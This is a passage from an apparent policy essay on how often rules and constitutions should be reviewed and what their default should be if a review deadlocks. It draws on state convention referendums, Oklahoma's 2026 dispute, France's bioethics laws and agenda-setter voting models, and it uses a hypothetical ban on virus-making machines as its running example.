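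Two states began asking voters instead in 1792 (Dinan 2022, *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*). Kentucky's first constitution provided for a one-time pair of votes, and a convention met in 1799 after voters said yes in both 1797 and 1798. New Hampshire replaced its compulsory convention with a compulsory question every seven years, an interval it lengthened to ten in 1964. This made it much easier to keep the status quo, because voters could end the review at its first step, whereas delegates to a compulsory convention had to meet and discuss the constitution.

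New York adopted the question in 1846, and Michigan, Maryland, Ohio and Iowa followed within about a decade. Oklahoma included it in its original constitution of 1907, and Missouri voters added it through a citizens' petition in 1921. Six more states adopted it between 1950 and 1973. Benjamin, in *The mandatory constitutional convention question referendum*, thinks many of these later adoptions may have come from the Model State Constitution, a template for reformers.

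Defenders of the idea wanted different things from it. Some wanted a route to reform that didn't depend on politicians who benefit from a flawed system. Others shared Jefferson's view that each generation should define its government anew. Benjamin also describes a conservative case, in which the vote tests whether reformers have support and gives them an outlet for their energy. People who held this view expected voters to keep the existing constitution most of the time, so they would count a long run of "no" votes as a success.

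### The record so far

Benjamin cites a 1970 review by Robert J. Martineau, who found 72 automatic votes between the founding of the country and 1969. Twenty of them, or 28 per cent, led to conventions. New Hampshire held 11 of the 20, and until 1964 a convention was the only way to amend its constitution. Benjamin counts 25 more votes in roughly the last three decades of the twentieth century, which led to four conventions, two in New Hampshire and one each in Hawaii and Rhode Island. These counts add up to 24 conventions. Dinan's total for the whole period is 25, apparently because it includes Kentucky's.

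Rhode Island was the last state to vote on amendments from a convention. In 1984, the first time the state used its clause requiring it to ask voters about a convention, they approved one by 159,801 to 137,096. The delegates sent 14 amendments to the ballot in 1986, according to Ballotpedia's *Convention-referred constitutional amendment*.

Snider's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, on concon.info, lists 36 votes in these states between 1986 and 2022. Rhode Island's vote in 2024 and Michigan's in 2026 bring the total to 38, none of which led to a convention. Adding the votes since 1970 to Martineau's 72 gives roughly 125 automatic votes, about one in five of which led to a convention.

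The table gives each state's most recent vote. The percentages leave out blank ballots.

| State | Interval | Latest vote | Result | Next vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 10 years | 2022 | 29.6% yes | 2032 |
| Hawaii | 10 years | 2018 | 25.6% yes | 2028 |
| Iowa | 10 years | 2020 | 29.4% yes | 2030 |
| New Hampshire | 10 years | 2022 | 33.9% yes | 2032 |
| Rhode Island | 10 years | 2024 | Rejected | 2034 |
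| Michigan | 16 years | 2026 | Rejected | 2042 |
| Connecticut | 20 years | 2008 | 40.6% yes | 2028 |
| Illinois | 20 years | 2008 | 32.8% yes | 2028 |
| Maryland | 20 years | 2010 | 54.4% yes, no convention | 2030 |
| Missouri | 20 years | 2022 | 32.2% yes | 2042 |
| Montana | 20 years | 2010 | 41.5% yes | 2030 |
| New York | 20 years | 2017 | 17.0% yes | 2037 |
| Ohio | 20 years | 2012 | 31.9% yes | 2032 |
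| Oklahoma | 20 years | 1970 | 23.7% yes | In dispute |

New Yorkers rejected a convention in 2017 by 2,910,868 to 594,820, the lowest yes share on Snider's list. Some earlier votes were much closer. New Hampshire came within about 7,000 votes of a convention in both 1992 and 2002, and 48 per cent of Rhode Islanders who answered the question in 2004 said yes.

Michigan is the most recent case. Its voters rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010, although the yes share rose each time, from 23 per cent to 28 and then 33. They rejected one again on 3 November 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Proposal 1 for constitutional convention fails in Michigan* (2026). More than 4.8 million people voted, a record for a Michigan midterm, so low turnout can't explain the result (Michigan Secretary of State, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election*, 2026).

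### Oklahoma stopped asking

Under Oklahoma's constitution, the convention question "shall be submitted to the people at least once in every twenty years". Voters rejected conventions in 1926, 1950 and 1970, each time by more than two to one. The question was due again by 1990 and by 2010, but officials didn't put it on the ballot either time. In 1994 legislators asked voters whether to abolish the requirement. Voters kept it by 469,494 to 432,606, according to figures in concon.info's *Oklahoma Constitutional Conventions*, but legislators continued to ignore it.

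They could do so partly because the clause doesn't name anyone to hold the vote. Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question* compares the wording in each state. The lieutenant governor must act in Alaska and Hawaii, the secretary of state in four other states, and the legislature in Maryland. The remaining states, except Oklahoma, have election laws that make officials responsible for preparing the ballot. Oklahoma is the only one where neither the constitution nor a statute explicitly makes anyone responsible.

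Missing the vote caused no disruption because Oklahoma's constitution stayed in force by default, exactly as it would have after a "no". If a missed vote had made the constitution lapse, the state would have faced having none in 1991, and legislators would probably have found a way to hold the vote.

In 2026, Oklahoma's legislators came close to asking voters about a convention in which all 149 of them would have served as the delegates. The House passed the resolution by 72 to 23 on 25 March, according to a blog post in *Oklahoma Civics Class* (GenXpletives, 2026). The Senate leader, Lonnie Paxton, was a co-author, but he set the resolution aside on 20 April, and it lapsed when the session ended. Paxton objected that the House would have more than twice as many delegates as the Senate.

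Governor Kevin Stitt then ordered a vote himself, issuing a proclamation on 25 August that scheduled State Question 848 for 6 April 2027. He also created a commission to recommend procedures for a convention. Stitt argued that the 20-year requirement takes effect without further legislation and that a governor must see that the laws are carried out. His order cited Robert L. Williams, a delegate to the convention that wrote Oklahoma's constitution and later the state's chief justice. Williams had written that the secretary of state must submit the question "without any additional legislation".

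The state's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, replied that a question can reach the ballot only if the legislature passes a bill or joint resolution. Drew Edmondson, a former attorney general, agreed that the governor had no such power. On 8 September, Mark McBride, a former Republican legislator, asked the Oklahoma Supreme Court to stop the vote. His lawyers argue that the clause is too incomplete to enforce by itself because it does not specify who must act, by what procedure, at which election or with what wording (Hoberock, 2026, *Lawsuit filed to stop Oklahoma Constitutional Convention vote*). The court had not ruled by 21 November.

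The constitution's wording supports both sides. The 20-year deadline is plainly compulsory, and McBride's reading would let the legislature avoid it indefinitely by doing nothing. But the same sentence requires voters to approve "the law providing for such convention", which suggests that legislators should write that law before the vote. State Question 848 puts the vote first and leaves the law until later.

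The vote may not happen even if Stitt wins in court. His term ends on 11 January 2027, and his successor could cancel the election, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Stitt move creating Oklahoma ballot measure is illegal, critics say*. If voters approve a convention, it cannot meet until the legislature passes a law on its rules and delegates, according to a spokesperson for Stitt. Legislators would then have another chance to prevent a convention by not acting. In the early 1920s, Iowa's voters approved a convention, but the legislature refused to pass the law needed to hold it, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*.

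### When a blank ballot counts as a "no"

In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted for a convention than against one, but neither state held one. Opponents argued that a convention needed the support of more than half of everyone who took part in the election. Under that rule, voting for governor but skipping the convention question has the same effect as voting no.

In Hawaii's 1996 vote, yes beat no by 163,869 to 160,153, a lead of 3,716 votes and 50.6 per cent of the answers. If blank ballots count against a convention, yes has to exceed the noes and blanks combined, so 3,716 blanks, or about one voter in 88, were enough to defeat it. In Hawaii's 2018 vote, 28,529 people, or about one in 14, left the question blank. Benjamin reports that the courts sided with those who wanted blanks counted in 1996.

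Maryland's majority was larger, at 897,239 to 751,228, or 54.4 per cent. The lead was 146,011 votes, so by the same calculation the convention failed if at least one voter in 12 skipped the question. Snider blames the legislatures in both states, which he says exploited vague wording about which total a majority is measured against.

This way of counting creates a deadlock range in a vote that otherwise wouldn't have one. Suppose 100 people go to the polls and 10 leave the question blank. If 40 to 50 people vote yes, neither side has a majority of the 100, so the continuation default applies. With 46 to 50 yes votes, yes loses under the default despite having more votes than no.

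The effect grows with the number of voters who skip the question, and many can. In New York's 1997 vote, 1,693,788 voters left it blank, more than voted yes and more than voted no. New York didn't count the blanks, and the convention still lost by a wide margin. Under the stricter rule, it would have needed a yes from nearly 84 per cent of those who answered. People leave a question blank for many reasons, such as not having heard of it or not having turned the ballot over. It seems wrong to read a blank as a wish to keep the constitution, for the same reasons that weakened Madison's argument from silence.

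Michigan once had the same rule. Until 1960, a convention there needed a majority of all the votes cast in the election, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)*. That year, citizens rewrote the clause by petition. Snider credits that change with opening the way to the convention of 1961–62, which produced the state's present constitution.

There is a case for requiring more than a bare majority, though. When Hawaii voted again in 1998, voters rejected a convention by 244,753 to 140,688. Alaska had a similar reversal. Its voters approved a convention by 439 votes in 1970, someone sued the state for running the election incorrectly, and nearly two-thirds voted no in 1972. In both states the first majority seems to have been weak. A threshold of 55 per cent of the answers would guard against that openly, and would not depend on how many people skip the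 question.

### Why voters keep refusing

In 36 of the 38 votes since 1986, more people voted against a convention than for it, so blank ballots didn't decide the result. Voters may be content with the constitutions they have, though New York's 1997 vote is hard to explain that way. Benjamin describes a state where the legislature hadn't passed a budget on time for 13 years, incumbents almost never lost, and local taxes were among the highest in the country while many city children got a poor education. Governor Mario Cuomo had backed a convention and appointed a commission to prepare for one, and nearly every daily newspaper supported it. Voters still rejected it by 1,579,390 to 929,415. They were hardly satisfied with their government, though they may not have blamed the constitution for the state's problems.

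Fear of what a convention might do fits the evidence better. Dinan reports that voters worry about opening a "Pandora's box", because delegates could take up unexpected subjects. Benjamin notes that New York cannot limit a convention's agenda, and that eight of the other states with automatic votes are in a similar position. A voter who wants to change one clause therefore has to risk changes to others they want to keep.

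Michigan's 2026 election offers a rough test. Voters rejected a convention but approved new campaign finance restrictions by a large margin, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026), so they were willing to change the rules of politics when they could read the change beforehand. The longer record suggests the same, since Michigan voters have approved 60 per cent of the measures their legislature has put to them since 1880, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Ballot Measures*.

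Whether voters call a convention also depends on whether they have other ways to change the constitution. New Hampshire's voters called conventions often when they had no alternative, and have called none since 1982. Legislators gained the power to propose amendments in 1964, but two more conventions followed, so the timing fits only loosely. Still, it makes sense that people would avoid a risky method once they have a safer one. In six of the states with automatic votes, citizens can also propose amendments by petition.

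Organized groups have the same fear as individual voters, and more money to campaign with. House (2026) reported in *Michigan elections* that labor, business and issue groups together spent nearly $3 million against Michigan's convention. They warned that a convention could waste money and let special interests overturn provisions that voters had approved, such as the right to abortion added in 2022. Wendy Block of the Michigan Chamber of Commerce predicted "years of uncertainty and gridlock". Groups that disagree on most issues can cooperate here because each has won something in the existing constitution. A convention might give any of them more, but none can be sure of controlling it. Hope (2023) observes in *Michigan voters have rejected constitutional conventions since the 1970s* that parties and interest groups may change their position on the question depending on who holds power.

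The campaign's effect is harder to judge. Michigan voters had already rejected a convention by two to one in 2010, long before there was an abortion amendment to protect. The money probably reinforced voters' existing caution.

Legislators dislike conventions partly because, according to Dinan, they fear that delegates will weaken the legislature, take over the political agenda, and become well known enough to run against sitting members. Besides refusing to hold the vote, legislators can refuse to pay for preparation and then argue that an unprepared convention would be too risky, a tactic Benjamin describes. Their resistance helps explain what happened in Oklahoma and Iowa, but not why five in six New Yorkers who answered the question in 2017 said no.

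Conventions of every kind have also become rare, so the automatic vote is probably not to blame. Dinan counts 250 state conventions, nearly all of them between the 1770s and the 1970s. Legislatures called 82 of these by choice, for reasons unconnected with joining, leaving or rejoining the Union, most often because legislative seats were divided unfairly between regions. In the 1960s, the US Supreme Court required districts of equal population, which set off a last wave of conventions but may also have removed the most common reason to want one. A scheduled vote is likely to lead to a convention only when people have a grievance that seems worth the risk.

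### Is the question worth asking?

Snider (2026) argues in *Lawmakers have ignored an Oklahoma constitutional edict for years* that legislators have a conflict of interest whenever they revise their own powers. He traces the remedy to Massachusetts in the late 1770s, where voters elected separate delegates to propose a constitution and then voted on the result. But legislators could still decline to call a convention, so 14 states added a vote on whether to call one, which is supposed to bypass the legislature. Snider calls this account of the vote "Legislature Bypass Theory".

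A citizens' petition can also bypass legislators, but normally only on a single subject. Snider values a convention's open agenda because it lets delegates take up reforms that politicians in both parties dislike, such as term limits or ethics oversight. He argues that Oklahoma should hold its vote even if voters reject a convention, because holding the vote affirms that the people have final authority over their constitution. He also doubts that courts will enforce the requirement if Stitt's order fails, because judges in other states have often treated such disputes as political questions outside their power.

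Critics worry that a convention could take up any subject. Edmondson warned that Oklahoma legislators with the power to hold one could remove protections they have long found inconvenient, such as the trust that keeps the state's tobacco settlement money out of their reach and the rule that a bill may cover only one subject, which the state's courts have used to strike down many laws. Senator Shane Jett, who supports a convention, wants it to write an abortion ban into the constitution, the sort of proposal that would lead many other people to vote against holding one.

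Edmondson's warning exposes a weakness in Snider's theory. A convention bypasses the legislature only if the delegates are independent of it, and the resolution that nearly reached Oklahoma's voters in 2026 would have made every legislator a delegate. In an older example from Dinan, Virginia's legislative seats favoured the east. People in the west forced a convention in 1829, but it made only minimal changes to the districts. Delegates elected from unfair districts are unlikely to redraw them. State Question 848 does not say who the delegates would be, so Oklahomans who voted yes in April would not know whether they had bypassed their legislators or given them more power.

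Oklahomans seem to want to be asked. After refusing a convention three times, they voted in 1994 to keep the question. In a September 2026 survey, judging by the headline that concon.info lists, people also supported holding the vote but would vote no. These views are consistent, because a person can like the existing constitution and still want the right to refuse a new one at regular intervals.

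A "no" vote is better evidence of consent than silence, but it covers the constitution as a whole. New Yorkers showed in 2017 that they preferred their constitution to an unknown set of changes, which is weak evidence of what they thought of any one clause. A scheduled review of a single limit, like the ban on virus-making machines, would get a clearer answer because people would be voting on the rule itself. Florida's revision commission comes closer to this by putting finished proposals on the ballot without first asking voters whether it should meet.

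## How often should a review come, and what should start it?

Michigan asks its voters every 16 years whether to hold a constitutional convention. Justin Long, a law professor at Wayne State University, explained the interval to WCMU by saying that people need a few years to notice a serious problem with the structure of government, and that by year 16 they can judge whether it works. That is a reason to avoid very short intervals between reviews. But with very long intervals, a rule that has gone wrong keeps doing harm until somebody looks at it again.

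### A simple model of the interval

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a council reviews a rule every T years, and each review costs R, including everyone's time. Each year, a sound rule has a probability h of going wrong because circumstances have changed. A wrong rule costs c a year until the next review, when the council notices the problem and fixes it.

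Reviews cost R/T a year on average. A rule that goes wrong will do so, on average, about halfway between two reviews, so it does harm for roughly T/2 years. Multiplying that by the chance of its going wrong and the yearly harm gives the second half of the total:

yearly cost ≈ R/T + chT/2

Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

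T = √(2R/(ch))

Suppose a review costs as much as four years under a wrong rule, so that R = 4c. The best interval is then 20 years if h is 2 per cent and 10 years if h is 8 per cent. Because of the square root, a rule that goes out of date four times as fast needs reviews only twice as often.

The interval also doesn't need to be exact. With h at 2 per cent, a review every 10 years or every 40 costs only a quarter more than one every 20, so a drafter who can't decide between 16 years and 20 can pick either.

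The approximation works only when a rule is unlikely to go wrong between reviews. It overstates the harm because it treats a rule that is already wrong as if it could go wrong again. An exact calculation gives review intervals of about 23 years instead of 20, and 14 instead of 10. At an h of 25 per cent, the formula fails completely. It recommends a review every five or six years, but a rule stays sound for only four years on average after each review, and a review costs as much as four years of harm, so no schedule would be worth its cost. Reviews would have to become cheaper before it made sense to hold more of them.

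The model also omits the damage a review can do to a sound rule. Under a lapse default, a deadlocked council may end a limit that people still need. Suppose each review has a 5 per cent chance of ending a needed limit, and that losing the limit does as much harm as 240 years of a wrong rule. This adds an expected harm of 12c to each review and doubles the best interval to 40 years when h is 2 per cent. The right interval for the ban on virus-making machines therefore depends on its default.

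### Seven years in Pennsylvania and Vermont

Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 provided for a Council of Censors, which voters would elect every seven years. Section 47, which Meader quotes in *The Council of Censors* (1899), set out its role. The censors could reprimand officials, order impeachments, recommend the repeal of laws and call a convention to amend the constitution, according to the POWER Library, a digital archive in Pennsylvania, and nobody else could start an amendment.

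Pennsylvania's first Council of Censors was due to meet on Monday, 10 November 1783, but too few members came, and they adjourned from day to day until Thursday, according to the Pennsylvania Archives' *Minutes of the Council of Censors*. The council needed two-thirds of its members to call a convention, and it was so split between parties that it achieved nothing, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pennsylvania Constitution of 1776*. It never met again. In 1789, a year before the next council was due, the legislature ignored the procedure and called a convention itself, and the new constitution of 1790 left the censors out.

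After a failed review, people must wait a full interval for the next one, and even seven years can be too long. Pennsylvanians who wanted changes in 1784 had no lawful way to try again until 1790, and they broke the rule rather than wait.

Vermont copied the council in 1777 and kept it for almost a century. Its 13 censors served for one year and checked whether the government had followed the constitution over the previous seven years, according to VermontBiz. In 1786 Vermont became the first state to amend its constitution by a method laid down in that constitution, according to the Vermont State Archives' *Amending the Constitution*.

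Large changes still took a long time. The Ethan Allen Institute's *Revive the Council of Censors*, which argues for bringing the council back, says that a convention approved adding a Senate to Vermont's single-chamber legislature only on the fifth try, in 1836, by 116 votes to 113. If each try needed a new council, the five tries spanned at least 28 years. The last convention, in 1870, rejected women's suffrage by 233 to 1, and the council ended that year. The Senate vote better supports a fixed schedule, because after each of four defeats its supporters knew when they could try again.

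### How long constitutions last without a schedule

Most national constitutions have no end date, yet many don't last long. The political scientist Zachary Elkins and the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on constitutions around the world for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found that only half last more than 19 years, which is also Jefferson's number. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), written when the project covered some 760 constitutions, gives an average age of 16 years, with about 10 in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. Ginsburg said there is "a lot of infant mortality".

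Elkins describes the pattern in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions Like Marriage* with a hazard rate, which is the chance that a constitution ends at a given age if it has lasted that long. The h in the model is also a hazard rate. If the risk were the same at every age and half of all constitutions ended within 19 years, the hazard would be about 3.6 per cent a year. At that rate, with R still at 4c, the short formula gives an interval of 15 years and the exact calculation gives 18.

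This doesn't support Jefferson. The figure of 4c is made up, and the end of a constitution is poor evidence that it had become wrong, since a coup can end a good constitution and a bad one can survive because it suits the people in power. Ginsburg's remark about infant mortality is more useful to a drafter. If new rules are the most likely to fail, the first review should come early and later ones can be further apart.

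The same research casts doubt on relying on scheduled reviews alone. Nardi (2009), in *Book Review*, summarizes it as finding that constitutions last decades longer if many people take part in writing them, if they are detailed, and if they are easy to amend or reinterpret. The US Constitution, which is short and very hard to amend, is an exception. People have less reason to throw out a rule if they can fix it when they find a fault.

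### France's late bioethics reviews

France's bioethics laws cover embryo research, genetic tests, organ donation and assisted reproduction. Since 1994, each major version has required Parliament to re-examine it within a set time, and the old law stays in force in the meantime. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Une catharsis* calls the review clause a curiosity in French law and its timetable partly theoretical.

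The timetable has slipped every time.

| Law | Review due | Next law passed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1999 | 2004 | About 5 years |
| 2004 | 2009 | 2011 | About 2 years |
| 2011 | 2018 | 2021 | About 3 years |
| 2021 | 2028 | Not yet due | |

The first deadline had already passed when Aschieri (2000), in *Question écrite n° 40072*, asked the government what it intended to do. The government replied that it had been preparing for over a year and would introduce a bill in 2000. In a later answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, it said the draft's next stage would come in February 2001. In the third round, public debates opened in January 2018, the year of the deadline. The cabinet did not see a bill until July 2019, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La loi de bioéthique sur les rails*.

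Legislators face few consequences when a review is late, as in Oklahoma. In the model, if five years had been the right interval for the 1994 laws, reviewing them every ten years instead would have raised the yearly cost to the public by only a quarter. The harm could be much worse if the science changed quickly during the delay.

French politicians have also argued about whether to fix a date at all. The government left the five-year clause out of the bill that became the 2011 law, telling the Assemblée nationale that a periodic deadline seemed unsuited to science, which can speed up suddenly. The final law set a deadline anyway, at seven years. While working on the next law, Parliament accepted *Amendement n° 2307* (Romeiro Dias, 2019), which cut this to five. The next year, *Amendement n° 1429* (Dharréville, Bello and colleagues, 2020) restored the seven-year deadline so that bioethics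 would not follow the electoral calendar. French presidents serve five years, so a five-year review could land at the same stage of every presidency. Under the seven-year rule, the next review falls in 2028, the year after a presidential election.

The 2021 law requires public debates before any bioethics reform, and at least every five years if there is no bill. The national ethics committee (CCNE) held the debates for the current round from 21 January to 25 May 2026, according to its *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026). They drew about 20,000 people to 330 events. The committee published a summary in June and, in early December, its own Opinion 153, which it calls a "compass" for the next law.

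Parliament's evaluation of the 2021 law was due within four years, by August 2025, and appeared about ten months late, but it shows what reviewers can learn by waiting. The law opened assisted reproduction to single women and to couples of women. *L'évaluation de l'application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (Leseul, Berthet and colleagues, 2026) found that treatment with donated sperm had since increased sixfold. Officials had greatly underestimated demand from single women. The law also allowed women to freeze their eggs without a medical reason, and clinics could treat only 18,000 of the more than 60,000 who applied. A review after one year would have missed much of this. But Leseul and colleagues expect that their findings will probably need updating before 2028, because the field is changing fast.

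### Dates, events and petitions

A calendar date is the hardest trigger to dispute because nobody has to prove that circumstances have changed, and people who benefit from a rule can't claim that it is too early to discuss it. Those responsible for a review can still fail to hold it, as Oklahoma's legislators did. The larger weakness is that whoever picks the date has to guess how fast circumstances will change.

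An event can start a review when there is something new to consider. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests limits on claiming resources in space that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. A drafter could use a similar condition to start a review, for example by requiring the council to reconsider the ban on virus-making machines as soon as laboratories can produce a vaccine against any new virus within a month.

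If an event triggers the review, somebody has to certify that the event has happened. People who want to keep the ban would say that the vaccines aren't good enough, and it would be even harder to agree on whether an intelligence explosion had started. A guardian might have the best information, but letting it certify the event would give it control over reviews of its own rules. An event trigger also covers only what the drafters foresaw. If the ban turned out to block cures for cancer, the vaccine condition wouldn't start a review for that reason.

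If enough people sign a petition, the council must hold a review, so petitions can deal with problems that nobody foresaw. They also address Jefferson's complaint that the people cannot call themselves together. But gathering signatures takes money and organization, and companies hoping to sell the machines would have plenty of both. The losing side could also start collecting signatures again the day after a vote, so the clause would need a minimum gap between petitions on the same rule.

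French practice combines these triggers. A planned reform starts the public debates early, and the five-year limit applies if no reform comes. Legislators can also act between reviews, as they did on embryo research in 2013. Jean-François Delfraissy, president of the CCNE, told a parliamentary hearing that he had changed his mind about whether a bioethics law every seven years was the right system (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 93*, 2026). He now seems to favour it because the hardest questions involve several fields. Separate reviews for each new technology could miss those questions.

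### A clock that counts computation

Twenty years could be far too long if AI speeds up research and the economy. Suppose each calendar year brings ten years' worth of change at the old pace, so that a 20-year interval spans 200 years' worth. In the model, h rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and a wrong rule does ten times as much harm a year. If a review costs no more than before, the best interval falls from 20 years to two.

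For this situation, MacAskill suggests measuring a law's term in computation instead of years. If AI systems did most of the research, the total computation used would track how much thinking had been done since the last decision much better than the number of years would.

The timing would depend heavily on how fast computing grew. Suppose drafters set the budget at 20 years of computation at the current rate, and the rate then doubles every year. The world would use up the first budget in just under four years, the second in about 11 more months, and the third in about seven more. Reviews would soon come due faster than any council could hold them, unless each budget was larger than the last.

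Raw computation is also an imperfect measure of progress. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, and a data center may be producing films instead of science. Somebody would have to count operations in every country, including in data centers whose owners would rather hide them. People who wanted an early review could trigger one by running useless calculations. If the rule under review limited computing itself, stricter enforcement by the guardian would make people wait longer for a chance to change it.

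### When reviews come too often

Frequent reviews can also fail by becoming a formality. Reviewers who heard the same arguments last year and expect to hear them again have little reason to prepare. Members of the public stop attending, while lobbyists keep coming because it is their job. US law requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, but for decades Congress skipped these reviews.

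Inattention can cancel out the benefit of meeting more often. With a careful review every 20 years, a bad rule lasts ten years on average before somebody fixes it. If the council meets every five years but pays so little attention that it spots the problem only one time in four, the bad rule lasts 17½ years on average.

The time a review takes also limits how often one can come. France took three and a half years to go from opening its debates in 2018 to a new law, so it could not repeat that process every two years however fast science moved. Delfraissy wrote in CCNE's summary of the 2026 debates that science already advances faster than the rules for it. AI might help reviewers gather evidence and draft options more quickly, but people would still need time to argue about what they want.

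For the ban on virus-making machines, a reasonable clause might require a review after 20 years at the latest, let a listed event or a large petition trigger it sooner, and forbid another review within three years of the last. An emergency exception to the three-year limit would be sensible, since three years could be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

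## Who prevails in a deadlock under each default?

A drafter who specifies when the council must review the ban on virus-making machines must also choose a voting threshold and a default. Together, these determine how many members can prevail over the rest.

### How the threshold changes the deadlock range

With a threshold of 60 votes, the council deadlocks when the ban has 41 to 59 supporters. So 41 opponents are enough to end the ban under a lapse default, and 41 supporters are enough to keep it under a continuation default.

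If the drafter raises the threshold to 75, the deadlock range runs from 26 to 74, and 26 members can get whatever outcome the default favours. A council of N members with a threshold of M deadlocks when support is between N − M + 1 and M − 1. For a council of 100, that range covers 49 levels of support at a threshold of 75, 19 at 60, and only a tie at 51. When a high threshold applies to both renewal and repeal, its main effect is that the council decides less often and the drafter's default applies more often, although people often want a high threshold so that every decision has broad backing.

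The thresholds for renewal and repeal don't have to match. In a 100-member body where everyone votes, a ban that lapses unless 41 members renew it has the same outcome as a ban that continues unless 60 members repeal it. The outcomes differ when too few members vote or no vote is held, because the first ban then ends and the second continues. If the threshold is based on all members rather than those present, absences favor the default. A ban with 65 supporters would lapse under a 60-vote renewal rule if six of them missed the vote.

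### Who gains power from an end date

The legal scholar Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws "differ only in their respective default rules". But passing any law takes so much effort that this difference has large consequences. One came up when the first US Congress debated whether an act on import duties needed an end date. Some members thought it didn't, because a later Congress could always repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal.

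Gerry's point still holds, because repealing a law over a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house. A president backed by 34 of the 100 senators can therefore preserve a permanent law that everyone else wants to end. If the law has an end date, either house can end it by declining to renew it. Gersen concludes that temporary laws strengthen the legislature against the president and shift power from the majority that passed a law to later majorities. Madison proposed the end date for the import duties and won, months before he warned Jefferson against letting all laws expire.

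Vetoes would have the same effect on a worldwide limit. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can by itself keep the limits in place, but if the default were for them to lapse, either country could end them by refusing to renew.

An end date may also make legislators reconsider a law. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that this would force a regular public debate in which the opposition could warn the public. Gersen finds this plausible but unproven. A later Congress might well repeal a plainly harmful law anyway, and legislators may pass a temporary law more easily and examine its renewal less closely. He still favours temporary laws for newly recognized risks, where the first response is often a guess. Kysar (2011) replies that end dates give legislators little extra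 information or flexibility, that legislators probably cannot tell how long a law should last, and that supporters of temporary laws understate the drawbacks.

Better information is a weak reason to choose a lapse default, because a scheduled review can provide it without the threat that the rule will end. France's bioethics laws, for example, stay in force until Parliament replaces them, and their reviews have still produced public debates and detailed evaluations.

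### Why a lapse default can produce stricter rules

The council has so far voted only on whether to keep the ban as it stands. Reviewers can usually change a rule too, and somebody has to draft the change. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes how much power the drafter has when everyone else can only accept or reject the draft. The paper considers officials such as school superintendents, who propose a budget to local voters. If a majority votes no, a fallback budget fixed by law applies.

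We can apply their *agenda-setter model* to the council by measuring the ban's strictness on a scale from 0, where anyone may own a virus-making machine, to 100, where even research on such machines is illegal. The median member is the one in the middle when members are ranked by how strict a rule they want. Suppose this member wants 50 and dislikes a rule more the further it is from 50 in either direction. The chair wants 90, and only the chair may make a proposal. A simple majority decides, and a member who is indifferent votes yes.

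If the rule lapses to 0 when members deadlock, the median member has to choose between a rule 40 points too strict and one 50 points too lax. The median member accepts 90, as does everyone who wants a stricter rule than the median member does, so the chair gets exactly what they wanted. If the rule instead stays at its present level of 60, it is within 10 points of the median member's ideal, and the median member rejects anything higher. The chair then gets no more than 60, so the lapse default produces a much stricter rule even though it sounds more permissive.

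It would have the opposite effect for a chair who wanted a lax rule. The table shows the result for a strict chair and for a chair who wants 10.

| Level if the proposal fails | Result if the chair wants 90 | Result if the chair wants 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 |

Under a lapse default, the rule ends up at 10 or 90, depending on who holds the chair. If the default is instead to continue the present level of 60, the rule ends up between 40 and 60, whichever chair drafts it. A lapse default reliably makes the chair more powerful because the members have much to fear from a failed vote.

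A higher voting threshold can restrain the chair under a continuation default yet do nothing under a lapse default. Suppose the council needs 60 votes and that, counting from the laxest member, the 41st wants 45 and the 60th wants 55. If the rule lapses to 0 without a decision, a strict chair must now win over the 41st member, who is 45 points away from both 0 and 90 and so still accepts 90. If the rule instead continues at 60, a lax chair must win over the 60th member and can lower it only to 50, rather than the 40 possible under the lower threshold.

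Romer and Rosenthal applied the result to sunset legislation. In 1976, members of Congress had proposed a bill requiring federal programmes to seek fresh authority at least every five years, hoping to eliminate wasteful ones. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill could instead increase spending on programmes that most legislators wanted to keep. An agency that drafted its own budget could ask for more if the alternative was no programme at all, especially if the committees supervising it were too busy to write a rival proposal. Romer and Rosenthal thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better.

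All of this depends on the chair being the only member who can make proposals. If any member could, someone would propose 50, and a majority would prefer it to 90. Rosenthal later wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Allowing more than one vote, however, can make the chair even stronger. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) examines a proposer who can keep revising a plan over many rounds, when the plan divides benefits and costs among the members and no single member has a veto. With enough rounds, the proposer gets very nearly their favourite plan, whatever the initial default. This result is more relevant to a ban with exemptions for particular countries or industries, which would give members plenty to divide, than to a choice of a single level of strictness.

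### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts came close to meeting the model's conditions. A district needed voters' approval to spend more than a set amount, which was based on its 1916 spending and rose by 6 per cent a year. If voters refused, the district fell back on that amount, which in many districts was zero or too little to open the schools.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971, and its results support the model. Earlier work on the same elections had found that officials could threaten voters with the fallback most effectively when it was too low to keep the schools running. The threat was real, since some districts had closed their schools for months after voters refused a budget, though this was rare.

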